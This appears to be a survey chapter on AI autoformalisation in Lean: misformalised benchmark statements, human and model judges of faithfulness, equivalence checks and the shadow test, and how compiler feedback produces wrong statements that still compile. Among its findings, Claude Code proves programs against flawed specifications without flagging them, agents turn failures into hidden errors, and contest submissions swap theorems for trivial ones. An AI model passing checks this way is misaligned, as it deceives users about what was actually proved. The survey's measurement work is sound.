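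Erdős often wrote unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem for his list. The text of Problem 728 needed repair. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n + C log n. As written, a = b = n works for any ε below 1 once n is large, because both products are then n!·n!. The repaired version rules this out by also requiring a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a constant C′ larger than C. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, proved a version with this upper bound in January 2026. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

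Maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run DeepMind's prover AlphaProof on the whole collection, looking for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalisations. So if a prover suddenly settles an open problem, the first thing to suspect is the statement. How often the statement turns out to be wrong depends on the source. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from the collection, two of which succeeded only after the team corrected the statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human review of all 44 conjectures about integer sequences resolved by another DeepMind system found no misformalisation. Sequences may be easier to formalise correctly because a contributor can compare a definition with the listed terms.

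Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in Formal Conjectures so far. Of these, 252 were translation errors, unlike the famous Problem 124. The informal text was clear, but the translator got it wrong, most often by using a wrong quantifier, omitting a hypothesis or overlooking a Lean convention. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and only 16 from errors in the source.

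Projects that reuse statements from Formal Conjectures inherit any mistakes that remain in them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a newer benchmark, takes 50 of its 68 statements from the collection. OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem also uses the collection's statement, changing only details such as imports and notation.

### Agents that find the faults

AI systems can find these mistakes as well as exploit them. In an early test, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known labels and asked about one type of fault at a time. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87%, with 30% of its alarms correct. The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because an alarm counted as false if the statement had a different type of fault from the one asked about.

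Agents that can work in Lean are better at finding faulty statements. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) studies benchmarks for verified programming, where an agent writes a program and proves that it meets a formal specification. In a preliminary experiment, provers that saw the specifications and programs but not the English descriptions exposed faults in 17 of 49 entries from the benchmark CLEVER and 6 of 189 from another, VERINA. Aristotle exposed them by proving the faulty statements false, and Claude Code by explaining the problems in its replies. Claude Code then used the descriptions to repair all 23 entries, and an agent built on top of it proved 20 of the repaired statements.

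In the main experiment, three agents each wrote a specification for each of the 161 CLEVER problems from its English description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's. An agent that couldn't had to argue either that one of the two was wrong or that both were defensible readings. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, identified faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every one. An earlier study that tested the specifications on sample inputs had flagged only 18. The typical fault was a slip in Lean, such as writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". For example, no program can satisfy "the list is non-empty and the output is its largest element", because the list might be empty.

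GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 largely agreed with Claude. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 flawed entries, which include one further entry with a faulty helper definition, and Kimi K2.5 flagged 62. GPT-5.4 also flagged 8 of the 80 sound entries, though 5 of those 8 had ambiguous descriptions.

Much of this depended on asking the agents to compare specifications. When Claude only had to write a program and prove that it met the benchmark's specification, it reported a fault in 44 of the 81 flawed entries. In 34 others, it delivered a program and a valid proof that the program met the flawed specification. This happened in 13 of the 17 cases where the fault had made the specification too weak, and in 21 of the other 64.

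## How can anyone tell whether a formal statement says what was meant?

The error rates in the previous section all depend on somebody deciding whether a Lean statement matched its source. That person can read the statement or ask a language model to read it. If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can compare the statement with it inside Lean.

### Human review

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turned 20 research papers into Lean. It reports that four experts in mathematical optimisation compared the finished statements with the papers and found no discrepancy in 13 papers, but 21 unfaithful statements in the other seven. Every project had compiled without a `sorry`, so Lean did not flag these errors.

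Reviewers often disagree, however. Zhang and colleagues had three people with graduate training score 59 textbook translations by Harmonic's agent Aristotle from 0 to 10, counting 9 or 10 as faithful. Pairs of reviewers reached the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations. One reviewer judged 22 of 58 unfaithful (38%), another 10 of 56 (18%) and the third 8 of 59 (14%). By majority vote, 12 of 59 (20%) were unfaithful.

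Differences in the reviewers' strictness don't fully explain this. The same three people also scored 67 of a GPT-5.2 agent's translations that compiled but that two language-model judges had rejected. The reviewer who was harshest on Aristotle was the most lenient here, accepting 22.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a formal statement must spell out what a definition already guarantees. One exercise asks for a proof that the map x ↦ (x, 1) from a group G to G × H is an injective homomorphism. Aristotle's Lean statement asserts only that Mathlib's version of this map is injective, because Mathlib defines the map as a homomorphism. The reviewers gave the statement scores of 10, 7 and 6.

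Other disagreements come from mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove every mistake. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One left out the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. In another, a group was isomorphic to the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, which is impossible because 0 has no inverse.

Published labels have the same problem. ProofNetVerif contains 3,752 pairs, each with a reference statement and a candidate translation, and human verdicts on whether the candidate is faithful. In October 2026, two teams rechecked pairs with a positive verdict. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, overturned 102 of the 471 they reviewed. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, disputed 340 of 1,127. The original annotators compared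 the candidate with the English, while the two teams compared it with the reference, so not all of these disagreements are labelling mistakes. For example, Yu and colleagues reject a pair in which one statement says n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd natural number, and the other says so for every odd integer.

Any report of an error rate from human review should therefore state the number of reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts. Reviewers can easily distinguish a system that gets 30% of its statements wrong from one that gets 5% wrong, but they can't reliably distinguish 3% from 1% when they disagree on at least one case in eleven.

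### Language-model judges

An AI judge grades a translation by comparing the English statement with the Lean code, using a scoring guide. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the human majority on 54 of Aristotle's 59 translations (92%).

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Six of the 59 translations didn't compile, and the majority considered 47 of the other 53 faithful. A judge that accepted every translation that compiled and rejected the rest would have agreed with the majority 53 times. LeanScorer, a publicly available model-based scorer, agreed only 45 times. When most translations are good, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge spots the bad ones.

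It's more useful to look at acceptances and rejections separately. The human majority confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges accepted, but only 4 of the 7 that compiled and that they rejected. It also confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections for the GPT-5.2 agent. So the two judges seldom accept a bad translation but quite often reject a good one. Gemini, for instance, gave 5 out of 10 to a translation of "every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups" that every human reviewer accepted. (The 44 also depends on the majority rule. If every available reviewer has to accept a translation, the count falls to 34 of 46.)

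Using two judges adds limited protection because their errors are correlated. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems, Gemini also accepted 1,309. Weaker judges can disagree much more. *FormalScience* (2026) compared about 6,000 pairs of verdicts from GPT-4.1 mini and a small Qwen model, and found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.37. For the two strongest translators, in over 95% of the disagreements the Qwen model rejected a translation that GPT-4.1 mini accepted. A report's error rate would therefore be quite different depending on which of these two judges it used.

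Judges also overlook small changes. Yu and colleagues made 50 pairs of statements that differ in a detail, such as "group" in one and "commutative group" in the other. LeanScorer, which grades a statement piece by piece and combines the grades, accepted 42% of the altered statements. In a separate test by Mohammad and Sheikh, a judge caught 63% of the unfaithful statements.

### What a rejection means

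Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling translations are unfaithful. A judge wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. As a share of all the compiling translations, it then rejects e(1 − m) that really are wrong and (1 − e)f that are fine. The share of its rejections that are real errors is therefore

e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

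If a judge with f = m = 10% checks 1,000 translations and e is 30%, then 300 are wrong and the judge rejects 270 of them. It also rejects 70 of the 700 good ones, so 270 of its 340 rejections, or 79%, are correct.

Now suppose a better system gets only 1% wrong. The judge rejects 9 of the 10 bad translations and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only 9 of its 108 rejections, or 8%, are real errors. Anyone who counted every rejection as an error would report an error rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%. The rate measured this way will never fall much below 10%, however good the translator becomes. With these values of f and m, most of the judge's rejections are mistaken when e is below 10%.

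Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only 4 of them. The reviewers were also models, and one was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work. In a trial on cases with human labels, this kind of review had missed about one error in six. But some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency is clear without any reviewer. In ten cases it accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one by the other model. Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of these cases, including a pair with identical text that received grades of 10 and 2.

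Adding Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge helped only a little. Real errors made up 7% of the translations the first judge rejected and 12% of those both judges rejected. Showing GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions behind each statement didn't help. When it regraded 16 translations that it had rejected but humans considered faithful, it accepted the same 8 with or without the definitions.

According to the formula, the judge's acceptances are more reliable. With e at 1%, only 1 of the 892 translations it accepts is wrong. If f and m are the same for every system, the judge still ranks the systems correctly. Its rejections are best used as a list of statements for a person to reread.

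### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a trusted formal statement R already exists, one can ask entirely within Lean whether a candidate C means the same thing. A method called BEq tries to prove that R implies C and that C implies R. For each direction, it declares one statement as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and looks for a proof of the other that uses that theorem. It first tries a library search, then a language model restricted to eleven of Lean's proof commands.

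*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, which replaces the language model with fixed strategies. On ProofNetVerif, 98.0% of the translations BEq+ accepted were faithful (its precision), but it accepted 48.3% of the faithful translations (its recall), up from 30.9% for library search alone. So when BEq+ finds no proof, this doesn't show that the statements differ.

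A more basic problem is the one that came up with the extreme value theorem, that any two provable statements imply each other. Yu and colleagues give the example

1 + 1 = 2 ↔ Fermat's Last Theorem

Both statements now have Lean proofs, so a prover can establish each implication by proving the conclusion without using the assumption. BEq+ is precise mainly because its proof search is too weak to do this often, but it can when the facts are easy. Yu and colleagues gave it 50 pairs of unrelated simple truths, such as n · 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings, and it accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs as equivalent.

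A stronger prover accepts more pairs of statements that people consider different. Of 2,236 pairs that people labelled as different, BEq+ accepted 2 on its own and 16 when Yu and colleagues added GPT-5.6 Luna to the search. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for 104 pairs that they considered non-equivalent. With two of their four prompts, it proved that each statement implies the other for 43 and 45 of the pairs.

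Li and colleagues' remedy is to let any model write the proof, but accept it only if it turns one statement into the other by rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library, changing variables, or weakening the statement in a few simple ways. With the best prompt, this method certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. Most of the 104 were chosen for relabelling because the method had failed to certify them, so the zero partly results from how the pairs were labelled. A version that uses no language model provides better evidence, since it accepted none of the 832 pairs in its test that the original annotators had labelled as different.

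Yu and colleagues instead compare hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions. Their program accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but it also rejected 32% of the pairs that they judged equivalent in their own audit. For example, it treats "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" as different statements.

### The shadow test

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowBench*, break the intended theorem into smaller ones. Call the intended formal statement T and the agent's version T̂. A language model drafts a set of simpler consequences S₁, …, Sₙ of T, which Han and colleagues call shadows. Lean confirms that T implies each shadow and that together the shadows imply T, and an expert steps in if this fails. The agent's theorem passes if it compiles and satisfies two kinds of check:

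- forward: T̂ ⇒ S₁, T̂ ⇒ S₂, …, T̂ ⇒ Sₙ
- backward: S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T̂

The forward checks catch a theorem that claims too little, and the backward check catches one that claims too much.

For example, let T be "if 6 divides n, then 2 divides n and 3 divides n". Its shadows are S₁, "if 6 divides n, then 2 divides n", and S₂, "if 6 divides n, then 3 divides n". If an agent omits the second conclusion and writes only S₁, the backward check succeeds because S₁ is one of the shadows, but the forward check for S₂ fails. If an agent omits the hypothesis and writes "every n is divisible by 2 and by 3", the forward checks succeed because this statement implies both shadows. The backward check fails because the shadows are true and the agent's statement is false for n = 1.

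There is a catch in the first case. S₂ is a true theorem, so strictly speaking every statement implies it, including the agent's incomplete one. The check fails only because its proof is a fixed script that has to get S₂ out of the agent's theorem, here called `main`:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n := by
  exact (main n h).2
```

The `.2` takes the second half of the conclusion of `main`, so the script doesn't compile if there isn't one. The test avoids BEq's problem by keeping its proofs simple, and 77% of them use only the `exact` command. If an agent has named things differently, the language model Qwen3-235B tries to write a proof that connects the two versions. A much stronger prover in that role might connect unrelated theorems.

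Han and colleagues tested the method on 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. Two experts reviewed all the compiled output from six agent set-ups. The published rates work out to 242 theorems, of which the experts considered 43 faithful.

| Test | Accepted | Faithful among those | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 242 | 43 | 0.178 | 1.000 |
| Panel of judges | 17 | 4 | 0.235 | 0.093 |
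| BEq+ | 20 | 8 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Shadow test | 40 | 40 | 1.000 | 0.930 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each voted three times on the panel. Even though its prompt included the reference statement, the panel agreed with the experts less often (79%) than if it had rejected all 242 theorems (82%). These problems are much harder to judge than the textbook statements of Zhang and colleagues, because the formalisations are long and contain several definitions and lemmas of their own. Precision also depends on the share of translations that are faithful. On shorter exercises translated by a small Llama model, 80% of the translations that compiled were faithful, and a panel of judges reached a precision of 0.865.

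The shadow test had perfect precision, but on only 40 theorems, so its true precision could plausibly be as low as 93%. It rejected three theorems that the experts accepted, each time because the agent had used different names for its auxiliary definitions and lemmas.

Some of the rejected theorems are easy to misread. Brahmagupta's formula gives the area of a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle in terms of its sides. Claude Code's version assumes that a number K equals a certain sum of two triangle areas and correctly proves the formula for K, but the area of the quadrilateral never appears in the theorem. In a problem from algebraic geometry, two Claude models defined a "projective" morphism as a proper one, which is a weaker property. The theorem that projective morphisms are proper then followed immediately.

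A mistake like this is in the definition, so the final theorem reads correctly. BEq+ compares only the final theorem, which Han and colleagues blame for its low precision. The shadow test caught the mistake because its shadow requires a property that projective morphisms have but proper ones may lack. However, the test can miss a mistake in a definition if no shadow checks for it.

Preparing the shadows and their proofs took about ten minutes per problem, and the same set can grade any number of agents, which makes the shadow test good for comparing agents on a benchmark. But the test requires a correct formal statement to start with, so it is of little use to a mathematician checking whether an agent has translated a new theorem properly.

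Mohammad and Sheikh try to do without the reference. A language model lists facts that should follow from the English sentence and facts that should not, and another step translates them into Lean. Their method then tests which of these facts the candidate implies. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. They designed the facts to expose the four kinds of error in the benchmark, so the method may do less well on other kinds. If the model gets the meaning of the English wrong, its facts can contain the same mistake as the candidate. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that the method can't detect a change of convention that makes no difference to what Lean can prove.

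### Faulty references and ambiguous sources

Any method that compares a candidate statement with a reference will accept a candidate that repeats the reference's mistakes. When Han and colleagues applied the shadow test to ProofNet, they left out 31% of its problems because earlier work had found faults in the reference statements. They also withdrew one of their own topology problems after finding an error in its reference.

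Sometimes the English doesn't determine a single formal statement. Yu and colleagues point out that "f is a constant function" could mean that all values of f are equal, or that there is some value c that f always takes. The two differ when f goes from the empty set to the empty set, because then no such c exists. Two of the 227 textbook statements used by Zhang and colleagues refer to a "matrix group" without saying whether the group has to be topologically closed. In such cases, a reviewer who rejects a translation may only be reading the English differently.

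If the source is false as written, a judge has no consistent basis for a verdict. One of the textbooks says that if a product of two spaces is compact, then both spaces are compact, which fails when one space is empty and the other isn't compact. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 10 to a literal translation of this false claim and rejected a version that added the missing condition. For a false claim about angles, it rejected the literal translation and accepted the corrected version.

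## Do tools reduce wrong statements or only make them compile?

Lean's error messages show an agent that a name doesn't exist or a type is wrong, but not whether the code states what the mathematician meant. An agent that repairs its code until the errors stop may end up with the right theorem or a different one that also compiles. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each happens by running one model on 227 textbook statements with each of eight sets of tools.

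### Eight versions of one agent

All eight versions used GPT-5.2, each with a different combination of three tools, from none to all three: compiler feedback, search of Mathlib and the web, and a first draft from Herald, a smaller model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Every version was told to translate the statement without proving it and to end the theorem with `sorry`.

A run ended when Lean first accepted the file, when the agent declared it had finished, or after 24 steps. The instructions told the agent to check the meaning before finishing, but the program did not enforce this. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted it.

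| Tools | Compiled | Faithful | Rejected | Rejected share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 | 17% |
| Drafting | 65 | 56 | 9 | 14% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 | 27% |
| Drafting, search | 121 | 84 | 37 | 31% |
| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 37% |
| Feedback, search | 189 | 132 | 57 | 30% |
| Feedback, drafting | 207 | 122 | 85 | 41% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 | 34% |

Compiler feedback alone cut the number of translations that failed to compile from 173 to 24, but the judges rejected 45% of the additional translations that compiled.

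Feedback rarely spoiled a faithful translation. Of the 45 statements that GPT-5.2 translated faithfully without tools, 37 were still faithful with feedback, and 90 others became so. At least 59 of the 76 rejected translations were of statements for which the model had produced no working code without tools. So feedback mostly acted on visible failures, turning somewhat more than half of them into successes and the rest into hidden errors.

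The agent with all three tools made a typical hidden error when translating one exercise. In the exercise, an analytic function g on a region Z of the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and g sends every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's Lean code, the second condition is only that for every loop in Z, some loop can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at one point satisfies this, so the condition always holds. The formal statement therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with the origin removed. Lean accepted it because a `sorry` stood in place of the proof.

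### What each tool contributes

Zhang and colleagues calculated each tool's average effect by comparing the four versions with the tool to the four otherwise identical versions without it. The figures below are percentage points of the 227 statements, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Tool | Compiled | Faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +49.3 (44.5 to 54.0) | +27.2 (22.7 to 31.8) | +22.1 (18.0 to 26.3) |
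| Search | +9.7 (6.7 to 12.7) | +8.5 (5.4 to 11.6) | +1.2 (−1.8 to 4.3) |
| Drafting | +4.0 (1.3 to 6.6) | +1.0 (−1.9 to 3.7) | +3.0 (0.2 to 5.7) |

Feedback does the most good and also the most harm. Its effect on the faithful rate stays between 22 and 31 points when the judges' pass mark is set anywhere from 7 to 10. The share of extra compiling translations that were bad varied by subject. It was about a quarter in complex analysis, though the test has only 19 statements there, and more than half in algebra.

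Drafts from Herald hardly help, probably because Herald is a weaker translator than the model that receives them. On its own, Herald produced 49 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted only 23 of them.

The effect of search depends on whether feedback is available. Without feedback, search raised the faithful rate by 13.9 points. With feedback, the gain was only 3.1 points, which could be chance, but search lowered the share of rejected translations by 8.1 points (3.5 to 12.8) and the compile rate by 5.1 points. The agent also ran Lean about 30% less often. An agent that looks up the definitions seems to have less to repair, and some of the statements it would otherwise have mistranslated seem to fail to compile instead. That is a modest improvement, since people notice a failure to compile.

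### Long runs and repeated attempts

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the 908 runs that had compiler feedback by number of steps. The judges accepted the results of 82.9% of the runs that took one or two steps, 62.8% of those that took six to nine, and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

The last figure overstates the decline for hidden errors because it counts translations that never compiled as failures, and those runs usually continue to the 24-step limit. Of the 908 runs, 111 never compiled. If all of them are in the longest group, then 46 of its 157 runs did compile, and the judges accepted 18 of those, or 39%, which is still less than half the rate for the shortest runs. Long runs don't necessarily cause errors, because harder statements take more steps, but a user could reasonably treat a long run as a reason to reread the output.

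The results also vary more from one version to the next than the totals show. Adding search to feedback turned 30 unfaithful or failed translations into faithful ones and did the reverse to 25 others, for a net gain of 5. Only 27 statements came out faithful in all eight versions, while 175 came out faithful in at least one. The agent with all three tools missed 44 of those 175, and its translations of 34 of those 44 still compiled. Picking the best of the eight attempts for each statement would give faithful translations of 77% of the statements instead of 58%, but checking whether the attempts compile in Lean can't identify the best one, because bad attempts often compile too.

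Repair can spoil correct translations even when the feedback concerns meaning. In *FormalRx* (2026), a verifier checked translations for errors of meaning and sent back the ones it flagged for another attempt. The compile rate rose from 51.4% to above 95%, but the three rounds fixed only 4, 6 and 3 translations. Each round also spoiled 2, partly because the verifier sent back some that were already right. When the scorer LeanScorer guided the repairs instead, the first round spoiled 5 and fixed none.

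### Are the rejected translations really wrong?

Some of the rise in rejections could come from the judges' mistakes. For the agent with all three tools, people confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as errors, or 27% of the translations that compiled. For GPT-5.2 without tools, two newer models reviewed the 9 rejections and classed 7 as errors, or 13% of the translations that compiled. So the share of confirmed errors still roughly doubles, although people did one review and models did the other.

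Nobody reviewed the 76 rejected translations from the agent that had only feedback. If four in five of them are real errors, as was true for the agent with all three tools, about 61 are wrong, or 30% of the feedback-only agent's compiling translations. An expert also read 70 translations from the agent with all three tools that both judges had accepted, and found 3 errors.

### Other models in the same loop

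The number of hidden errors depends on which model uses the tools. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same agent with all three tools. The two models produced 145 and 147 faithful translations, compared with 131 for GPT-5.2. Sonnet had 61 rejections, almost as many as GPT-5.2, but Gemini had only 25.

Without tools, Gemini produced 62 faithful translations and 3 rejected ones. Tools added 85 faithful translations and 22 rejected ones, a much better ratio than GPT-5.2's. Gemini was also one of the judges, but favouring its own work doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.2 judging alone accepted the same number, 147. Gemini left more statements uncompiled than GPT-5.2 did, 55 against 29.

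In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) tested compiler feedback on 300 competition problems with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had up to five rounds to repair its code. When the model could also read the solution to each problem, feedback raised the share of translations that compiled from 73.0% to 96.0%, and the share that were also faithful from 54.3% to 74.3%. Nearly all of the extra compiling translations were faithful, and the share of compiling translations rejected as unfaithful fell slightly, from 26% to 23%.

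Results were worse when the model had to work without the solutions. In a version of the system that splits translation into four stages, feedback raised the compile rate from 62.0% to 95.7%, but the faithful rate rose only from 29.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the compiling output was unfaithful both before and after feedback.

Competition problems mostly ask for an answer, such as the largest number with some property, while a Lean theorem has to assert something. A translator who doesn't know the answer can write "there exists a number such that…", as the four-stage system was designed to do, or guess an answer, which compiles even if it is wrong. Hirtz and colleagues found that their judge tended to reject the first kind of statement, and they attribute 76.8% of their final system's rejections to this. The true share of errors is therefore probably much lower than half. When the same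 model translated in a single step, it put a guessed answer into about 73% of its statements.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) compares kinds of feedback on the exercises in ProofNet. Replacing one general critique of each draft with feedback from several automatic checks raised the share of statements that the prover accepted from 66.8% to 91.4%, and the share that were faithful from 58.8% to 75.6%. The faithful share rose about two thirds as much as the accepted share, which looks like a better ratio than GPT-5.2's.

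### Harder theorems, with proofs

Han and colleagues built ShadowBench, a benchmark of 178 graduate- and research-level problems, to go with their shadow test. In this more demanding task, the agent has to write the statement, any definitions that Mathlib lacks, and a complete proof. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with and without Numina-Lean-Agent, a toolkit that lets the agent search Mathlib, inspect what remains to be proved after each step, and consult other language models.

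With Claude Opus 4.8, the toolkit raised Claude Code's compile rate from 20.2% to 61.8% and the share of problems that passed the shadow test from 2.8% to 11.2%. The table converts the published rates for all four models into problem counts.

| Agent | Compiled, without → with toolkit | Passed the shadow test | Compiled but failed the test | Failing share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 36 → 110 | 5 → 20 | 31 → 90 | 86% → 82% |
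| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 30 → 99 | 4 → 18 | 26 → 81 | 87% → 82% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 8 → 84 | 0 → 16 | 8 → 68 | 100% → 81% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3-235B | 9 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 11 | 89% → 92% |

With the toolkit, Opus 4.8 produced nearly three times as many theorems that compiled but failed the test, while their share of all compiled theorems hardly changed. Han and colleagues estimate that running all 178 problems cost $310 without the toolkit and $780 with it. For the extra $470, the model produced 15 more theorems that passed and 59 more that compiled but failed.

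Unlike the GPT-5.2 experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate compiler feedback. The agents without the toolkit were also prompted to check their files using Lean's error messages, so the difference comes from the toolkit as a whole.

The failing share is also probably a little too high, because the shadow test occasionally rejects a good theorem and experts did not review the output of Opus 4.8. Of the model's 110 compiling theorems, 20 passed both kinds of check and 65 passed neither. Another 20 passed only the backward check, which suggests that they claim too little, and 5 passed only the forward checks.

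The theorem that Han and colleagues give as an example of claiming too little looks like a good one. The intended lemma, a step towards the Fourier inversion theorem, is about a function with values in a complex vector space, multiplied by a Gaussian factor. Opus 4.8 proved it for real vector spaces. But every complex vector space is also a real one, and the Gaussian factor is a real number, so the intended lemma should follow from Opus 4.8's version in a few lines. That version failed the test because the test's fixed script didn't include those lines.

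A few such cases would not change the overall result, because the experts accepted fewer than one in five of the compiling theorems from the other three models.

### Why the two experiments differ

In the GPT-5.2 experiment, feedback more than doubled the share of compiling output that was rejected, while on ShadowBench the toolkit left the failing share above 80%. The results differ mainly because of how accurate the compiling output was without tools. Without feedback, GPT-5.2 compiled only the easier textbook statements, which it usually translated correctly. Feedback let it compile harder statements, which had a higher error rate. On ShadowBench, most of the few theorems that compiled without the toolkit were already wrong, so the failing share had little room to rise.

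Han and colleagues attribute the high failure rate to longer, multi-part theorems. Their reference proofs average 72 lines and 4.5 auxiliary definitions or lemmas, while those in ProofNet average about 3 lines and no auxiliary declarations. On ProofNet, the compile rates of 16 models without agent tools averaged only 2.1 points above their pass rates, and the largest gap was 7.8 points.

But length can't be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues divide their graduate-level problems into two levels by the length of the reference code. With the toolkit, Opus 4.8 passed 12 of the 52 longer problems (23%) but only 7 of the 113 shorter ones (6%). GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also did better on the longer ones. The need to invent definitions, or the choice of subjects, may matter more than the number of lines.

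The need for a proof also changes which errors get through. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the false statement about logarithms compiled because nobody had to prove it. On ShadowBench, the kernel would have rejected any attempt at a proof, so the wrong theorems that survive are ones that the agent could prove. Many of those are easier than the intended theorem. That fits the results for Opus 4.8, where 20 theorems passed only the backward check and 5 passed only the forward checks. (It also means that a correct translation counts for nothing if the agent can't finish the proof.)

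A public contest in 2026 used an early version of ShadowBench and drew 27 teams. On average, 61.6% of a team's submissions compiled, but the mean score was 11.1%, even with partial credit for passing some of the checks. Many of the low-scoring submissions had replaced the theorem with a trivial one. None of the five teams with the highest compile rates was among the five with the highest scores.

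The contest also complicates the finding that long runs go wrong. Submissions that took more turns tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.56), as did those with more lemmas and definitions (0.59). Within one agent, a long run often means the statement is hard, but across agents, more turns may mean that a team built a more thorough system.

### The newest models

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the 227 textbook statements to two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 214 statements (94.3%) and Claude Opus 5.5's for 218 (96.0%), both more than GPT-5.2 achieved with all its tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time. It accepted 189 translations (83.3%) from each model, compared with 47 (20.7%) of its own translations written without tools.

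GPT-5.2 rejected 25 of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 29 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but the model-based review classed only 1 of Astra's and 3 of Opus's rejected translations as translation errors. Counting every translation that either reviewing model flagged at any stage raises the count to 4 for each system.

The clearest error came when Opus 5.5 translated into Lean a formula for the number of different abelian (commutative) groups of order n. Its code was meant to count the ways of making a set of n elements into such a group, treating two as the same if they give isomorphic groups. But Lean compared every pair using the set's default multiplication, so they all came out the same and the count was always 1, whereas the formula gives 2 for n = 4. A person could easily miss this mistake, since nothing in the wording of the theorem is wrong.

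These results make compiler feedback matter much less for textbook mathematics, because newer models leave it fewer statements to repair. It helped GPT-5.2 because three quarters of that model's unaided translations didn't compile, but repairing so many also created many chances to introduce hidden errors. GPT-6 Astra left only 13 statements that didn't compile and Opus 5.5 only 9, so even if a repair loop mistranslated every one, it would add hidden errors to at most 6% of the statements. Zhang and colleagues didn't run either model with tools, so the actual figure is unknown.

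The review covered only rejected translations, so nobody checked the 378 that the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted. In the expert's sample, 3 of the 70 accepted translations by the GPT-5.2 agent were wrong. If the newer models' accepted translations are wrong equally often, each model has roughly 8 undetected errors, and 4% to 5% of its compiling translations are wrong, compared with about 30% for the GPT-5.2 agent. The estimate for the newer models is probably too high, because a model that makes fewer mistakes should also have fewer that the judge misses. However, the textbooks are on GitHub, so the newer models may have seen these statements in training.

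Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, found errors by another recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without using a judge. They took 626 competition problems that each have a single correct answer, and had a prover try to prove the Lean statement with different answers filled in. If two different answers both have proofs, the statement must be wrong. In one example, 12 candies are shared out so that each child gets 4, and the task is to find the number of children. The Lean version requires only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 have proofs.

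This check flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's statements. The true error rate is higher because the check misses wrong statements that have only one provable answer, and those for which the small provers Lin and colleagues used couldn't prove a second answer. For a set of weaker translators that anyone can download, the check flagged at least 6.1%.

Better models have also improved results with the same repair loop. Hirtz and colleagues ran their full system, which gives feedback on meaning as well as compilation, with three generations of Qwen. The share of compiling translations that were rejected fell from 47% with Qwen3-32B to 19% with Qwen3.6-27B and 13% with Qwen3.8-27B.

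All of these recent gains are on textbook exercises and competition problems. The strongest model Han and colleagues tested on ShadowBench was Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5. More than four fifths of its compiling theorems failed the shadow test.

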